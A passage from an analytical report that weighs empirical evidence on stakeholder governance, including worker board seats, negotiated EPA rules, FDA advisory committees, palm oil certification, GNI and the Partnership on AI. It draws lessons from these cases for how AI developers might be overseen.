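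This weakens one version of the claim that shared control harms innovation, namely that investors will refuse to fund it. That version matters for AI developers because they need enormous sums for data centres. But the researchers did not measure new products or the pace of research, and a firm can own more equipment without inventing more. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a later overview by Jäger and Schoefer (2026), lists innovation and financial performance among the questions that remain open.

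The main weakness of this evidence for judging stronger bodies is that the worker directors had little power. Shareholders held two thirds of the seats and could always outvote them, though in practice most votes were unanimous. Most of the companies were also small, and German workers already had other ways to influence their employers. For example, they could elect works councils, which deal with matters like working hours and dismissals. Worker directors may have done no visible harm because they changed very little.

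Evidence from other countries is similar. Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, and Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in wages and larger gains in productivity. Finnish companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, which often gives workers information rather than votes. Research on large French companies after a 2015 reform found similar results, even though French labour relations are more hostile. Across 14 European democracies, ten major reforms had no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or national income per person, but the estimates are imprecise.

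None of this research covers a board on which outsiders could stop a product. Staff representatives on an AI developer's board would not necessarily favour caution, given how many OpenAI employees backed Sam Altman against the company's board.

### Writing environmental rules by agreement

A US agency normally drafts a regulation itself, publishes the draft for comment and then issues the final version. In negotiated rulemaking, it first brings together representatives of the affected groups to agree on a draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes how they weigh their priorities and make trade-offs until they have a text that all of them can accept. The agency still makes the final decision and issues the rule.

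Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits, because they thought people would seldom sue over rules they had helped write. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested both claims at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had completed more negotiated rules than any other agency. Six of its 12 negotiated rules ended up in court. Government Executive's *Study* (1998) reports that only about a quarter of all EPA rules face a legal challenge, and that the negotiated rules took at least as long as ordinary ones. Coglianese concluded that negotiation created new disputes and gave participants unrealistic expectations of what they could gain.

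Twelve rules is a small sample. If each had a one-in-four chance of being challenged in court, six or more would be challenged about 5% of the time. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate. If it picked the most contentious ones, they would have attracted more lawsuits anyway. If it picked rules that looked easy to agree on, the comparison makes negotiation look more effective than it is.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had long promoted the method, disputed the figures. He objected to how Coglianese measured the time taken, argued that he had overlooked differences between kinds of lawsuit, and said that negotiated rules were better in any case. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had disregarded basic standards of research and had no credible evidence that the rules were better.

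Harter's point about lawsuits is reasonable in principle, because a dispute over one technical clause is less serious than an attempt to overturn a whole rule. But it can at most reduce the apparent harm from negotiation, and it doesn't show that negotiation prevented lawsuits, as originally promised. The disagreement about quality matters more and is harder to settle, since a rule can be quick and uncontested and still fail to protect anyone.

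Coglianese recommended forms of public participation that don't depend on consensus. The European code of practice for AI took roughly that approach. The EPA's experience suggests that requiring all the participants to agree would not have protected the code from lawsuits and might have slowed the process.

### Advice to the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, a task unusually similar to approving AI models. Before a difficult decision, it can consult an advisory committee. Most members are medical or scientific experts, but some represent patients, consumers or industry. The committees normally meet in public and vote, but the FDA can ignore the result.

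Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with the FDA's later actions, 88% matched.

Some of that agreement would happen even if the FDA ignored the votes. Committees favoured 71% of the new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%, so their decisions would match about 62% of the time if they were unrelated. The actual figure is well above that, but it doesn't measure the committees' influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict its decision, or the FDA may organise meetings to get the answer it wants. The same doubt applies to Meta's record of adopting its Oversight Board's recommendations.

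Whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on the period studied. The table counts votes on new drugs, but its second column leaves out eight votes that committees later replaced.

| Type of disagreement | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, no FDA approval | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

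A year after the vote, most disagreements between the FDA and its advisers were cases in which the FDA had not approved a drug the advisers favoured. By late 2022, most were cases in which it had approved a drug they had rejected. Among approved drugs, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review it.

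Earlier research on votes from 2008 to 2015 covered only one year after each vote, which made the FDA appear stricter. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the agency was more restrictive than its advisers after 23% of favourable votes, and less restrictive in 19% of cases. Disagreement was not significantly linked to media attention or to committee members' conflicts of interest.

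Unfavourable votes therefore tended to be followed by delay rather than permanent refusal. Two years can be enough to finish another trial of a medicine, but an AI model would be obsolete by then, so a similar delay would amount to a refusal.

### A regulator that stopped asking

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not requesting any. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 there were seven, and the FDA went against three of the votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Its rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 had been 16%, but seven votes are too few to establish a trend. The head of the FDA's drug centre said in September 2025 that he didn't think meetings about individual drugs were needed, though he later seemed to soften this position.

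On 30 April 2026, an FDA advisory committee considered a drug application for the first time in nine months. The advisers voted 6–3 against the breast cancer drug camizestrant, McKenzie reports in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. AstraZeneca had tested it on patients whose blood showed a mutation that makes standard treatment less effective, but whose scans didn't yet show their cancer getting worse. The drug increased the median time to progression from 9.2 to 16 months. But the trial hadn't tested whether switching drugs this early was better than waiting until scans showed progression, according to Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026). The FDA still approved the drug in September and required further studies.

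The FDA and its advisory committee had a reasonable disagreement about how much evidence is enough, and the public could follow it because the committee met in public. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* quotes one adviser who said he would have voted yes if patients had lived longer. A regulator that decided alone might never have revealed that the evidence was disputed.

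Advisers aren't always more cautious than the agency they advise. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, 2026). FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher complained of ad hoc committees whose members seemed committed to the administration's favourite causes.

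The FDA has many opportunities to influence who votes on its advisory committees. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that half the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. There are good reasons to appoint temporary members, since a cancer committee may need a specialist in one rare tumour. But the practice also allows a committee with permanent legal standing to have largely different members from one meeting to the next.

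The FDA may now be rebuilding its advisory committee system. In September 2026 it began a national search for expert members and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026), but it is uncertain how it will use them (Akin, *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees*, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the search, was due to leave on 4 December (BioSpace, *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*). An advisory body for AI would be less vulnerable to changes of leadership if the law specified which models it must review and required the regulator to publish its reasons for rejecting the body's advice.

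### Standards that companies choose to join

Many industries have voluntary initiatives in which companies and campaign groups set standards together. In July 2020 MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 international initiatives, including the Forest Stewardship Council. After a decade of research, MSI Integrity concluded that such initiatives had not protected people from abuses, held companies to account for them or given victims a remedy. Only 13% of the initiatives had people from affected communities on their governing bodies. MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives were useful for building trust and for learning.

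The review's strength is its breadth, but it had no comparison group. MSI Integrity mainly examined rules, membership and complaint procedures, and drew on others' research on results. An initiative with poor procedures might still reduce harm compared with having no initiative.

Kimberly Carlson and colleagues tested this directly for palm oil in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018). The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, another of the 40, has growers, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups on its board, and certifies plantations that meet its standard. The researchers used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare certified plantations with similar uncertified ones, covering about 188,000 square kilometres in all.

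Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their remaining forest a year. Carlson and colleagues estimated that these plantations would have lost 9.8% a year without certification, so certification reduced the rate of loss by about a third. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on the clearing of peat forest, which releases especially large amounts of carbon.

The total benefit was also small, because most plantations had little forest left when they were certified. By 2015 certified land held less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesia's oil palm plantations. The Roundtable adopted stricter rules on forests and peat in 2018, but these don't protect forest on the plantations of growers who decline to join.

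The main weakness of the comparison is that growers volunteered. The researchers could match plantations on observable features, such as location, but not on owners' attitudes to conservation. Owners who cared more about conservation might have cleared less forest anyway.

The same pattern could appear in AI. A voluntary standard is easiest to accept for companies that have little to give up, such as a developer that promises not to publish its model's weights when it had no plans to do so. The standard could then attract many signatures without covering the models it was meant to restrain. The share of the most dangerous models it covers would be a better measure of its success than the number of signatures.

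### Two initiatives run with technology companies

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has assessed technology companies for longer than any AI body has existed. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and several human rights organisations, academics and investors founded it in 2008 to respond to government demands for censorship or users' private data. Each member company regularly picks an assessor from a GNI-approved list to examine its policies and how it handled particular government requests. GNI's board, on which companies and the other three groups all have seats, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time.

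GNI's board considered three companies in the first round of assessments, five in the second and 11 in the third, which ended in 2020. All of them passed. Perhaps only careful companies join, or companies fix their problems before the assessor arrives. The standard may also be lenient, or the assessors may have been unable to see the worst cases. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a failure or a comparison with companies that aren't members.

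The last of these explanations became a serious concern in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. US law prevented companies from discussing many secret demands for data, even with GNI's assessors. The digital rights group EFF resigned from GNI that October because it no longer believed the companies could speak frankly about their own systems. GNI acknowledged the limits on what assessors could learn and pressed governments to let companies disclose more. This was a fair response, since GNI couldn't change the law, but it didn't make the assessments more complete.

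GNI still runs the assessments. They examine how companies respond to governments, so they wouldn't show whether a developer had released a dangerous model. A body that inspected models for military or intelligence uses could face the same secrecy problem.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft started the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice in AI with universities and non-profits. By 2020 it had around 100 members, more than half of them non-profits. It can't inspect or penalise companies.

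Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had found no evidence that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically, and it thought civil society's role was shrinking. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, but the partnership was unwilling to take such a firm position.

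One member's experience isn't a measurement, and companies might have behaved worse without the partnership. Its best defence is that it was set up for research and discussion, not to force companies to change. But accepting that defence also means accepting Access Now's main point, which is that non-profits lent their names to a body that could not require anything of the companies, and that their majority among the members gave them no more power over those companies.

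The partnership has since moved towards practical guidance. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large general-purpose models and a framework for AI-generated media, whose supporters included OpenAI and TikTok. Supporters agree to publish case studies of how they apply the framework. The case studies make it easier to see what a company did, although the company writes them itself.

### Rare disasters and self-selected companies

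All of these studies, like the figures on the fishery councils, measure frequent events such as pay rises, lawsuits and forest loss, rather than a catastrophe that might happen once or never.

Part of the difficulty is that a decade without a catastrophe can be only weak evidence that a governing body worked, and a single catastrophe only weak evidence that it didn't. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of a decade without one would be 37%. A body that halved each developer's risk would raise that to 61%. People could also be harmed while the evidence was being gathered.

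The effects of these bodies are also hard to isolate because the bodies are not set up at random. Careful companies may be more willing to accept oversight, which would make the oversight look more effective than it is. Governments often create regulators after a disaster, when the industry might have become safer anyway. Carrigan's finding that regulators with several jobs performed worse has a similar weakness, since Congress may have given those agencies the hardest problems. The German reform avoids most of this problem because a cutoff date determined which companies kept their worker directors, but legislation rarely allows such a comparison.

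A body for AI could produce better evidence of how well it works. Its staff could plant known faults in test models and record how many the reviewers found. If a developer released many similar updates, the body could randomly choose which ones received a longer review, and researchers could compare the faults that users later reported in each group. These experiments would measure how well the body catches ordinary faults, and they could show that a review process was useless before a disaster happened. They would provide much less evidence about whether the body could catch dangers that nobody had thought to plant.
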